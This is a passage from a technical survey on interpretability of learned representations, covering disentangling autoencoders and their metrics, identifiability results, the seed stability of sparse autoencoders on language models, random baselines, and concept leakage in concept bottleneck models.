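Chen, Li and colleagues argue that β-VAE works because it penalises total correlation. Their method, β-TCVAE, applies β only to that part of the KL penalty and leaves the other two parts with a weight of 1. This encourages the model to make its units independent without the extra pressure to discard information about the picture that makes β-VAE's reconstructions blurry.

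Kim and Mnih independently arrived at an equivalent objective, which they call FactorVAE. Calculating total correlation exactly would require a pass through the whole dataset at every step, so both methods estimate it. Chen, Li and colleagues use a weighted estimate from each small batch. Kim and Mnih shuffle each unit's values among the pictures in a batch, which breaks any dependence between units, and train a second network to tell shuffled representations from real ones. The easier they are to tell apart, the higher the estimated total correlation.

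On dSprites, the best FactorVAE setting averaged about 0.82 on Kim and Mnih's own disentanglement metric, compared with 0.73 for β-VAE at a similar reconstruction error. Both methods could find position and size but were worse at rotation and shape. Neither captured shape reliably, partly because dSprites has three distinct shapes, while the models' units vary continuously.

Independent units can still be uninformative or mix several factors. Kim and Mnih note that if every unit ignores the picture, total correlation is zero but the representation contains no information about the picture. If size and position are independent normal variables with equal spread, their sum and difference are also independent, so total correlation is zero for both the mixed encoder and the disentangled one. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues,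 2020) generalizes this problem, proving that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without assumptions about the models and the data.

### InfoGAN's reward for information

InfoGAN does without an autoencoder. It extends the generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns random noise into pictures and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. An ordinary generator can use its noise in any way, so a single noise variable usually has no clear meaning. Chen, Duan and colleagues split the input into noise z and a short code c, and train the generator G to minimise

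V(D, G) − λ I(c; G(z, c))

where V is the usual contest with the discriminator D, and the second term rewards mutual information between the code and the generated picture. The generator therefore has to use the code in a way that leaves a visible trace.

Mutual information is hard to compute, so InfoGAN uses a helper network Q to predict the code from each picture. The average log-probability that Q assigns to the true code, plus the entropy of the code, never exceeds the mutual information, so training can raise this sum instead. For a code with ten equally likely values, the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If Q always predicts the true code with certainty, the log-probability is zero and the sum reaches its maximum of 2.30. InfoGAN quickly reached that value on MNIST's handwritten digits.

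The ten values of the code mostly corresponded to the ten digits. Chen, Duan and colleagues matched each value to a digit and used the code to classify digits with a 5% error rate. One continuous code slanted the digits and another changed their width. On 3D faces, InfoGAN learned a code for face width, which a previous method that relied on labels had been unable to learn.

These results needed no labels in training, but the researchers chose a ten-way code for a dataset they knew contained ten digits. Higgins and colleagues object that InfoGAN depends on such choices and is unstable to train. When Kim and Mnih tried a more stable version on dSprites, with a three-way code for the three shapes, it learned only size, and the code meant for shape tended to encode position.

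### Latent traversals

After training has separated the units, we still have to find out what each one does, usually with a latent traversal. We encode a picture, change one unit in steps, typically from −3 to 3, while holding the others fixed, and decode the result at each step. If the picture shows a square, a unit for size should make the square grow without moving it. If the square also drifts to the left, the unit mixes size and position.

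Higgins and colleagues used traversals to compare models on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In the ordinary variational autoencoder, the unit that turned a head also changed its expression and apparent gender. β-VAE had a unit that turned the head with fewer other changes. It also had units for skin colour, image saturation and a change from an elderly man to a younger woman. The last unit combines age and gender, so even a successful traversal may reveal a unit that doesn't match one everyday concept.

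A traversal is an intervention, so it meets Madsen and colleagues' validity condition only if the decoder was trained to handle the values we try. A traversal of one picture may also be unrepresentative. Kim and Mnih say that comparing methods fairly would require looking at many traversals across pictures, training runs and stages of training, which takes too long and is too subjective. They add that there was no alternative for data without known factors.

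### What disentanglement metrics count as success

Researchers can score how well a model separates factors if they know the true ones, as they do for pictures drawn by a program. Higgins and colleagues generate pairs of pictures that share one factor, such as size, and differ at random in the others. They average the absolute differences between the two representations over many pairs and train a linear classifier to identify the shared factor from the result. If the model has separated the factors, accuracy should be high, because a unit that represents size should barely differ within pairs that share a size. On dSprites, β-VAE scored 99.23%, the ordinary variational autoencoder 61.58% and InfoGAN 73.5%. A method that used some labels scored 99.3%.

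The metric can give a perfect score to a model that has missed a factor. Kim and Mnih describe a β-VAE that represents horizontal position, vertical position and size but not rotation, yet still scores 100%. If none of the three units stays constant across the pairs, the classifier can identify rotation as the shared factor by elimination.

Kim and Mnih therefore hold one factor fixed across a batch of pictures, divide each unit's values by their usual spread, and find the unit that varies least. The model succeeds if knowing which unit varies least is enough to tell which factor they held fixed. A model without a unit for rotation can no longer succeed by elimination.

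Chen, Li and colleagues' mutual information gap measures disentanglement without a classifier. For each factor, it finds the two units that carry the most information about that factor, subtracts the smaller amount from the larger, and divides by the factor's entropy. The score is the average over all factors. For example, size in dSprites has six equally common values, so its entropy is ln 6, or 1.79 nats. If the best unit carries 1.5 nats about size and the second-best carries 0.3, the gap is 1.2/1.79, or 0.67. The score is highest when one unit carries all the information about each factor and no other unit carries any.

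That standard can give a low score to a sensible representation and a high score to one that mixes factors. Higgins and colleagues' model stored rotation in two units that behaved like the sine and cosine of the angle. This is a sensible way to represent a circle, but an ideal pair would carry equal information about the angle, so the gap would be zero. In another model, a single unit might take four values, for small red, large red, small blue and large blue squares, while the other units carry no information. We could read both colour and size from that unit alone, so the gap would be 1 for both factors even though the unit mixes them. Locatello and colleagues describe a measure by Eastwood and Williams that would detect this mixing, because it lowers the score when one unit helps to predict several factors.

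All these metrics require the true factors, which users of unsupervised disentanglement don't have. Kim and Mnih hoped that supervised metrics would help researchers develop and check unsupervised ones.

### Saliency maps for disentangled units

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested whether saliency maps could identify a unit's role. Their label-free method sums over all the units, which would be a mistake if each unit had its own meaning and readable map. They trained 120 models with three latent units on MNIST and 120 with six on dSprites. Each set contained 20 β-VAEs and 20 β-TCVAEs at each of three values of β (1, 5 and 10). For each model, they made a saliency map for every unit and measured how strongly the maps of different units correlated.

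If stronger disentanglement led units to focus on different parts of the picture, their maps should have become less similar as β rose. On MNIST they barely did, with a Spearman rank correlation of −.15 between β and map similarity. On dSprites the maps became more similar, with a correlation of .43.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also examined the model with the most distinct maps on each dataset, which should have been the easiest to read. On dSprites, one unit's map highlighted the inside of a square in one picture and only its edges in a similar picture. Several units' maps highlighted the same area. This model was a β-TCVAE with β = 1, which has the same objective as an ordinary variational autoencoder and so no added pressure to disentangle.

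Crabbé and van der Schaar explain that an encoder can read both position and size from a shape's edges, so even perfectly disentangled units can have nearly identical saliency maps. They conclude that disentanglement may be the wrong approach for identifying units by their maps, and that adding the maps together loses no interpretable information about single units.

The edges are probably only part of the explanation. The test used β as a stand-in for disentanglement, but Higgins and colleagues had found that too high a β entangles the factors again. Locatello and colleagues later found that raising β in these two kinds of model makes the units' noisy values less correlated but their means more correlated. Crabbé and van der Schaar's maps explain the means, so some maps may have become more alike because the units did. A high β also shuts units off, which leaves their maps little to explain.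 *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports that β = 4 can shut off three to five of ten units on dSprites.

A defender of disentanglement can reply that saliency maps were the wrong tool. A saliency map highlights the parts of the input that affect a unit, while a traversal varies the unit and shows how the picture changes. If one unit moves a square and another enlarges it, anyone can see the difference in a traversal, even if both saliency maps highlight the square's edges. This seems right for variational autoencoders, so the test counts against saliency maps more than against disentanglement. But a traversal needs a decoder, which a contrastive encoder such as Path Foundation may not have. It also needs output that people can interpret at a glance, such as pictures of chairs rather than spreadsheets.

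### Newer methods and data beyond pictures

Recent work has mostly refined these objectives. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) repeatedly splits β-TCVAE's total correlation into smaller terms. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) combines FactorVAE's penalty with discrete latent values. On Isaac3D, a standard image dataset with known factors, changing one unit in FactorVAE sometimes altered several factors, and the discrete version gave steadier control. The discrete version and β-VAE both had trouble with MPI3D, a dataset of robotic arm images. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* also found β-VAE weak on MPI3D, apparently because it had silenced necessary units, whereas FactorVAE rearranged the representation without silencing them.

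Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, tried to extend disentanglement to tables of numbers. They cite uses of it in medical imaging, single-cell gene expression and autonomous driving, and a 2025 study that classifies interference with satellite navigation signals. Their model, bfVAE, minimises

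reconstruction error + β · |KL − C| + γ · TC

where TC is the total correlation. Setting C and γ to zero gives β-VAE, and setting C to zero and β to 1 gives FactorVAE. Lang and colleagues think that the strong compression of β-VAE suits images, because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information. A table with a dozen columns has less repetition, so the same pressure may discard something important. A larger C lets the model keep more.

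To interpret the units without using the true factors, they quantify the traversal. They vary one unit over a grid of values, decode each result, and record how much each column of the table changes. Averaging these changes over many rows gives a heat map of units against columns. They then repeat this over several training runs and average the results, first matching units by the columns they affect, because unit 1 in one run may correspond to unit 3 in another.

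On a white wine dataset, one unit mainly affected fixed acidity, citric acid and pH, and another affected density, alcohol, residual sugar and total sulphur dioxide. In 2018 football World Cup statistics, one unit was associated with fouls, red cards, free kicks and possession. These groupings look sensible, but the football model had only 102 training rows, and a person reading a heat map can often think of an explanation for a group of columns.

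Lang and colleagues also propose a score between 0 and 1 that doesn't require known factors. It is high when different units affect different columns, the units together affect most of the columns, and the effects are spread over several units. The table gives their scores for six of the seven datasets. The two synthetic datasets have known factors, four in the smaller and six in the larger.

| Data | bfVAE | FactorVAE | β-VAE |
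|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic table, 15 columns | 0.891 | 0.807 | 0.366 |
| Synthetic table, 100 columns | 0.913 | 0.940 | 0.252 |
| Gene expression in tumours | 0.081 | 0.057 | 0.056 |
| Football statistics | 0.132 | 0.020 | 0.197 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.184 | 0.089 | 0.053 |
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | 0.116 | 0.052 | 0 |

On the synthetic tables, bfVAE recovered the right number of factors and scored well on the older metrics that use the true factors. All three methods in the table scored lower on the real data, and the drop was large for bfVAE and FactorVAE. Lang and colleagues attribute this to noise and to structure that doesn't separate cleanly. For example, a single gene may take part in several biological processes, so the units that represent those processes should overlap.

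The score also has a problem with images, where the "columns" are pixels. It is higher when units affect different pixels, but in the world of coloured squares, position and size both change the pixels around the edges. A model that separated the two perfectly would lose points for the overlap. This may partly explain why bfVAE scored only 0.116 on faces even though its traversals visibly changed hair, skin tone and head direction.

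## Whether meaningful structure can be found without labels

Lang and colleagues could check bfVAE's units against the true factors in their synthetic tables because they had chosen those factors themselves. Nobody knows the true factors for wines and faces, so the case for disentanglement depends on whether the data support one decomposition over the others. A representation is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it, up to harmless changes such as reordering the units. Without identifiability, two people can train equally good models on the same pictures, get units with different meanings, and have no way to tell from the pictures whose units are right.

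### Why the data alone are not enough

Suppose the size z₁ and horizontal position z₂ of our squares are independent standard normal variables. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Each new variable has mean 0 and variance ½(1 + 1) = 1. Their covariance is ½(1 − 1) = 0, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. So u₁ and u₂ are independent standard normals too.

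Suppose one decoder draws squares from z₁ and z₂. A second decoder can take u₁ and u₂, rotate them back to z₁ and z₂, and draw the same squares with the same probabilities, so both decoders fit any collection of pictures equally well. But raising the size by 1 raises u₁ by 0.71 and lowers u₂ by 0.71, so each of the second decoder's units mixes size with position.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proves that this problem extends beyond normal variables. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave the distribution unchanged while making every new unit depend on every factor. If the factors are uniform between 0 and 1, for example, we can convert them to normal variables, rotate those, and convert back. The values 0.84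 and 0.5 become 1 and 0, then 0.71 and −0.71, and finally 0.76 and 0.24. More data wouldn't help, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) points out, because the two models produce the same distribution of pictures.

The theorem rules out a method that works on arbitrary data without assumptions, but real data may have structure that a method can exploit. To do so, the model has to prefer some solutions over others, and the preferred solution has to be the true one for that data. In Burgess and colleagues' account, for example, β-VAE favours separate units only if the factors need different precision.

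### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to test whether existing methods make assumptions that suit the usual datasets. They compared six variants of the variational autoencoder, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, on seven image datasets with known factors. They trained each method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds for each strength. All the models had the same architecture and ten latent units.

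No method was consistently best. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A run with a good seed and a bad setting often scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good setting.

This would matter less if users could tell which runs had turned out well. Locatello and colleagues tried to identify them by reconstruction error, total correlation and other quantities that need no labels, and found no clear pattern. They also tried choosing a setting on one dataset with known factors and using it on another, and counted how often it did at least as well as a randomly selected model. On the same dataset and metric, with a new seed, it did so 80.7% of the time. The figure fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the metric also changed,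 which is not much better than chance.

Changing the metric matters because the metrics partly measure different things. In a longer version of the study, with over 14,000 models and eight datasets, Locatello and colleagues traced disagreements between the metrics to how each one defines disentanglement and how it estimates the relation between factors and units.

The 2019 study also tested the common claim that disentangled representations let people train classifiers on fewer labels. For each model, the researchers trained classifiers to predict the true factors from 100 examples and from 10,000, then divided the first accuracy by the second. Models with higher disentanglement scores didn't reliably have higher ratios.

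The hoped-for reduction in the number of labels needed didn't appear, though the ratio of accuracy from 100 examples to accuracy from 10,000 is an awkward measure of it. A representation that gives 45% and 50% scores 0.9, while one that gives 72% and 90% scores only 0.8, and most people would prefer the second. Locatello and colleagues urge caution, because few of their models were reliably disentangled, and they didn't test whether disentanglement helps with interpretability or fairness. They also fixed the penalty strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better with other values. The effect of the random seed is harder to attribute to these limitations.

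### Adding a little information about each picture

Independent component analysis is an older field with the same goal, recovering independent sources from a mixture of them. If the mixing is linear and the sources aren't normally distributed, the data determine the sources, because rotating them would generally make them dependent. If the mixing can be any nonlinear function, that guarantee no longer holds.

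In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) restored identifiability by using a second observation for each data point, called an auxiliary variable, such as the time the point was recorded. They trained a network to distinguish data points paired with their real times from data points paired with shuffled times. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to variational autoencoders. Their model, iVAE, replaces the fixed distribution of the latent units with one that depends on the auxiliary variable, and assumes that the factors are independent given that variable.

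Suppose we film the squares. Size and position both have variance 1 in the first part of the film, and size has variance 4 in the second. The rotated units have a covariance of ½(1 − 4) = −1.5 in the second part, so they are no longer independent, and a model that requires independence within each part rules them out. If only the average size changes between the parts, the covariance stays at zero and the model does not rule out the rotated units. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that the ambiguity remains whenever the factors are normal and only their means change.

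We need more than two parts to rule out every nonlinear mixture. The theorem requires that different factor values always give different noise-free pictures. It also requires the auxiliary variable to have at least nk + 1 values at which the factors' distributions differ in sufficiently varied ways, where n is the number of factors and k is the number of parameters that describe each factor's distribution. With four factors whose variances change but whose means don't, we would need at least five parts. Under some further technical conditions, the model then recovers each factor up to reordering and a possibly nonlinear change of scale.

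In a test with five artificial sources and 40 time segments, iVAE's units had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true sources. An ordinary variational autoencoder, β-VAE and β-TCVAE all failed to recover them. The researchers generated the data to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the test shows that the method can work when those assumptions hold. They also withdrew a claim that the proof covers discrete data after finding an error, so the theorem doesn't currently cover text. Their experiments suggest that the result may still hold for discrete data.

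### Learning from pairs

Another kind of extra information comes from pairs of pictures that share some factors, such as two nearby frames of a video. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, analysed when such pairs and other forms of weak supervision guarantee disentanglement. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, then showed that it is enough to know how many factors changed between the two pictures, even without knowing which ones.

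Pairs help because rotation spreads a small change over several units. If a square grows from size 1 to size 2 while its position stays at 1, only one unit of the disentangled encoder changes. Both rotated units change, from (1.41, 0) to (2.12, −0.71), so assuming that only one unit changes per pair can rule out the rotation.

The proof assumes independent, continuous factors with identical distributions, and a smooth decoder with a smooth inverse. It also assumes that the pairs vary enough in which factors they share. If size and position always changed together, no collection of pairs could separate them.

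The number of changed factors is usually unknown too, so the method estimates it. For each pair, it measures how much the encoder's distribution for each unit differs between the two pictures, and sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest differences. If the differences are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 3.1, the threshold is 1.6, and the method treats the first three units as shared. It averages each shared unit's distribution across the two pictures, so that the unit stores one value for both, and then trains on nearly the same objective as β-VAE.

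The researchers compared 6,000 models trained on pairs with 9,000 trained on single pictures, using five datasets. The models trained on pairs were clearly better disentangled, and they usually did best at β = 1, with no extra pressure to compress. Reconstruction error on the pairs helped identify the good models, so this time the researchers could choose among them without labels. Models with low error also tended to produce accurate classifiers, including when the researchers trained a classifier on, for example, objects of one colour and tested it on objects of other colours.

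This is the most convincing reply to the 2019 study, since it removes the need for labels both in training and in choosing a model. But the researchers made the pairs by resampling known factors, and even the photographs of a real robot arm came from a dataset with recorded factors. In ordinary video, a person walking towards the camera changes in size, position and lighting at once, and it's unclear how often the required variety occurs.

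### Rotations inside language models

Language models have a version of the rotation problem in their last layer, where each token's score is the dot product h · w of the hidden state and the token's vector. If R is a rotation, then (Rh) · (Rw) = h · w, so applying R to every hidden state and token vector leaves the predictions unchanged. Next-token training therefore can't give any single coordinate of this layer a fixed meaning.

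*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) reviews a result showing that if two models satisfy a certain assumption and make identical predictions, their representations can differ only by an invertible linear map. This rules out nonlinear differences but still allows rotations. Real models also never agree exactly, and the paper constructs pairs with nearly identical predictions and very different representations.

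Theories about concepts in language models add assumptions about how text is generated. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) assumes that an unknown process generates text from discrete concepts such as tense and sentiment. Under this assumption, a trained model's representation is approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of those concepts, given the text so far. This would help explain why linear probes work so well. However, probes are trained with labels that identify the direction to find, and anyone without labels still has to separate the mixture into individual concepts.

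One way to find meaningful structure without labels is to use pairs of examples. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) notes that methods that look for sparse shifts between concepts have a proof of identifiability, while typical sparse autoencoders do not. It adds that, in theory, a couple of examples in which two concepts vary separately can be enough to recover independent representations of them.

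Another way is to assume something about how concepts affect the input. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) shows that results from independent component analysis apply to explanations of trained encoders if the true components are independent. For dependent components, it proposes two other criteria. The stricter one requires different components to act on separate parts of the input. Our squares would fail this criterion because size and position both change the pixels along the edges.

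### Sparse autoencoders from different seeds

Training a sparse autoencoder to produce short descriptions also builds in an assumption, which might be enough to determine a single dictionary of features. One way to check is to train several autoencoders on the same activations from different random seeds and see whether they learn the same features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed and counted two features as shared if both their encoder and decoder vectors matched closely. For a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between two seeds. For a dictionary of 32,768 features on the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared between two seeds, and after nine seeds about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had appeared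 in no other. Many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, so a person reading a single dictionary would have little reason to suspect that another run might lack them.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had earlier reported a more encouraging result, that its training runs were robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose think the type of autoencoder explains part of the difference. They found more overlap between seeds with the older sparsity penalty than with TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients, and less overlap in larger dictionaries. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but shouldn't be treated as a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

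Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a less pessimistic picture in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model, and measured how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of the features turned up in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Switching off a random set of stable features damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than switching off four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. Unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation.

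The instability of these features looks a lot like the rotation problem. The unstable features rarely matched individually between runs, but as a group they occupied nearly the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 true features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the 80 reliably. They also found the plane, but they divided it into different features each time, and a feature from it reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

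The share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, so more training didn't remove the problem. With the older penalty, only 0.3% of features were unstable, but the dictionary explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK at similar sparsity. Pooling features from several runs and keeping the most stable ones gave a dictionary that was stable and accurate.

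I would still be careful about treating stability as evidence of truth, because an autoencoder with a consistent bias could produce the same error 96 times.

### Random baselines

An autoencoder could also produce convincing features from a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights and found features about as interpretable as those from trained models. A random network still passes on information about the words it receives, so a readable feature may describe the text and reveal little about what the model learned.

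Stability helps show whether features found without labels are meaningful. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though automated interpretability scores could remain high.

Madsen and colleagues cite the results of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* against post-hoc methods. In that paper, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead. They first generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder all explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

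They then trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, with some parts fixed at or near their random starting values. The table gives results for one type of autoencoder. Concept detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single feature; random guessing would give 0.50. Causal editing measures whether swapping features can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its output about which language Parisians speak.

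| Version | Variance explained | Concept detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Feature directions kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Feature directions fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder directions fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the baselines match trained autoencoders seems too strong. Across all their models and layers, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on concept detection and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

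The baseline that did best at editing also wasn't very random. It had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which allows a turn of up to 37 degrees. A vector that has turned that far can have a similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to its starting one. That is high for a space of 2,304 dimensions, where random directions have similarities near zero. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowers the 0.6 to 0.31. Editing then scored 0.681 and concept detection 0.637, so the baseline's freedom to turn explains only part of the result.

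Another reply is that the features may be meaningful in groups even if single ones aren't, which would fit the reproducible subspaces of Gerasimov and colleagues. Korznikov and colleagues answer that people label and edit features one at a time. When they also tested groups of five, the best baselines came within 3 to 8% of full training. They say their work criticizes how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders and is "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". I think that's right, because a good score on these tests is weak evidence unless it clearly beats a random baseline.

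### What a fixed concept list settles

Labels remove the rotation problem for the concepts they cover. If we train one unit to predict "red" and another to predict "large", rotating the two makes both predictions worse, so the unrotated pair has a lower training loss. Labels are also meant to keep each unit's meaning the same from run to run, which is the advantage Madsen and colleagues claim for Steerling-8B.

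Someone still has to choose the list of concepts. One person might label squares "red" and "large" while another labels them "warm-coloured" and "close to the edge", and each could train an accurate model.

The ambiguity also returns for concepts without labels. Steerling-8B has three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones, and its independence loss only discourages overlap between the two groups, without determining how the unnamed concepts divide information among themselves. The limit on how many can be active at once may favour some divisions over others, but sparse autoencoders have the same kind of preference and still learn unstable features. As far as I can tell, nobody has published a comparison of Steerling-8B's unnamed concepts across seeds.

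### What would settle the disagreement

For disentanglement, the most informative experiment would use ordinary video of scenes whose factors were recorded but hidden from the researchers. They would train and choose their models without labels, and only then compare the units with the recorded factors. The assumptions behind learning from pairs would hold well enough outside the laboratory if most seeds recovered the same factors, but not if the results varied as much as they did in 2019.

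Post-hoc methods need a similar test on networks built with known internal features. A method should recover rare features as well as common ones, find the same features when rerun with different random seeds, and beat random baselines by a wide margin. On ordinary language models, where nobody knows the true features, researchers could check whether dictionaries trained with different seeds predict the same effects from edits to the model.

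Several dictionaries might pass that last test equally well. If so, there may be no single right decomposition, and it would make more sense to ask which one is most useful for the task.

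## Whether a named unit carries only what its name says

Training with labels ties a unit to a concept, but it doesn't stop the unit from carrying other information. Suppose two species of bird both have red wings, and a concept bottleneck model scores "red wing" at 0.95 for the first species and 0.85 for the second. A reader would correctly conclude that both have red wings. But the next layer can separate the species with a threshold of 0.9, even though the difference in scores has nothing to do with red wings. Researchers call it leakage when a concept score carries information beyond the named concept.

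Joint training does little to discourage leakage. The usual loss for a concept that is present is −log of the score. Scoring one bird at 0.95 and the other at 0.85 gives an average loss of 0.107, compared with 0.105 if both are scored at 0.9. The difference in scores is a hidden code for the species. If the next layer could otherwise only guess between the two species, the code could cut its loss from 0.69 to nearly zero while adding only 0.002 to the average concept loss.

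Leakage can also make a correct intervention harmful. Suppose the next layer computes 20 × (score − 0.9) and predicts the first species when the result is positive. The two scores, 0.95 and 0.85, give 1 and −1, so both predictions are right. A birdwatcher then sees that the second bird's wing is red and raises its score to 1. The result becomes 2, and the model switches to the wrong species.

### Early evidence of leakage

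Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained models on the knee x-rays from Koh and colleagues' study, but gave each model only one concept. A predictor that received the true value of the same concept had an error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 that joint training reached with all ten concepts, so their single scores must have carried other information from the x-rays. Independently trained models had errors close to the predictor's.

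Even with independent training, though, saliency maps for "wing pattern" in the bird models highlighted the whole bird, as they did with joint training. Margeloiu and colleagues caution that existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks.

Leakage can occur without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network to score the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every remaining picture. They then trained a second network to predict from the two scores whether the digit was odd or even. Its accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

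Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a score depends on how far a picture is from the boundary between "yes" and "no". For example, a 9 might look slightly more like a 4 than a 0 does. These small differences preserve some of the arrangement of the original pictures, which the second network can use.

The researchers also tested whether an unnamed unit would absorb the extra information, as designers of side channels hope. In their artificial dataset, the correct answer was "yes" when at least two of three independent facts were true. Two of the facts determine the answer when they agree, which happens half the time. When they disagree, a guess is right half the time, so the best possible accuracy from two facts is 75%. A jointly trained bottleneck with only those two concepts exceeded 90%, so its named units must also have carried information about the third fact. An added unnamed unit didn't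 reliably learn the third fact, and it sometimes carried information about the other two.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) showed that leakage can make a model's concept predictions inaccurate even when its final predictions are mostly right. One jointly trained bird model identified the species in 82.1% of photographs but got all 112 concepts right in only 0.1%. Correcting concepts in jointly and sequentially trained models made their predictions worse, because each correction erased information that the final layer had learned to use.

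### Measures of leakage

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't directly hurt a model's performance. Accurate concepts can leak too. In one illustration, a model uses its score for "young" to encode the name of a basketball team, which helps it predict "male".

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the gap using two terms from information theory. A representation of a concept is sufficient if it keeps all the information about the concept, and minimal if it contains nothing else. The ordinary concept loss trains only for sufficiency.

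One recent pair of measures compares the predicted concepts with the true ones. For a predicted score ĉ, a true value c and an answer y, concept-task leakage is

I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)

averaged over the concepts, where I is mutual information. If the two red-winged species are equally common, the true value of "red wing" carries no information about which of them is in the picture, while the scores of 0.95 and 0.85 identify the species completely. The leakage is then ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Interconcept leakage makes the same comparison for the information that two concepts carry about each other.

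*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both measures to four designs, using one training run each. Concept-task leakage was 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.108 for a probabilistic bottleneck. The fourth design scored only 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the model uses its concepts to predict the answer.

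These quantities are also hard to estimate, especially when a long vector represents each concept. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) therefore uses artificial data in which researchers can control how much the answer depends on information outside the concepts. They can then check a measure against a known amount of leakage, which isn't possible with real data such as photographs of birds.

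### What the bird labels mean

Much of the evidence about concept bottlenecks comes from CUB, the bird dataset that Koh and colleagues used. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) asked whether the concepts can explain how accurately models identify the species.

For each photograph in CUB, one crowd worker originally marked which attributes were present and rated how certain each judgment was. Koh and colleagues replaced these per-image labels with class-level labels, which give every photograph of a species the attributes that most photographs of that species have. If most show a yellow belly, a photograph of the bird's back also gets the label "yellow belly".

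The workers' labels agree with the class-level labels on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the judgments workers were most certain about raises agreement to about 84%, so doubtful judgments explain little of the mismatch. In nearly two thirds of the conflicts, the worker saw an attribute that the class-level label marks as absent. This can happen when males and females of a species look different.

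In the audit, models trained on class-level labels predicted those labels with about 95% accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues argue that accuracy well above 82% is possible only if the model recognises the species and then predicts its typical attributes, visible or not. The 82% is only a rough limit, since some of the disagreement comes from workers' mistakes, which a good model wouldn't repeat. But a photograph of a bird's back doesn't show its yellow belly, so a model would have to infer the belly from something else.

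Havasi and colleagues' best model got all 112 concepts right in 81.4% of photographs and the species right in 81.7%. They took the high concept accuracy as evidence that their design had avoided leakage, but the two figures would also be nearly equal if the model first recognised the species and then filled in that species' attributes.

### How much the concepts can explain

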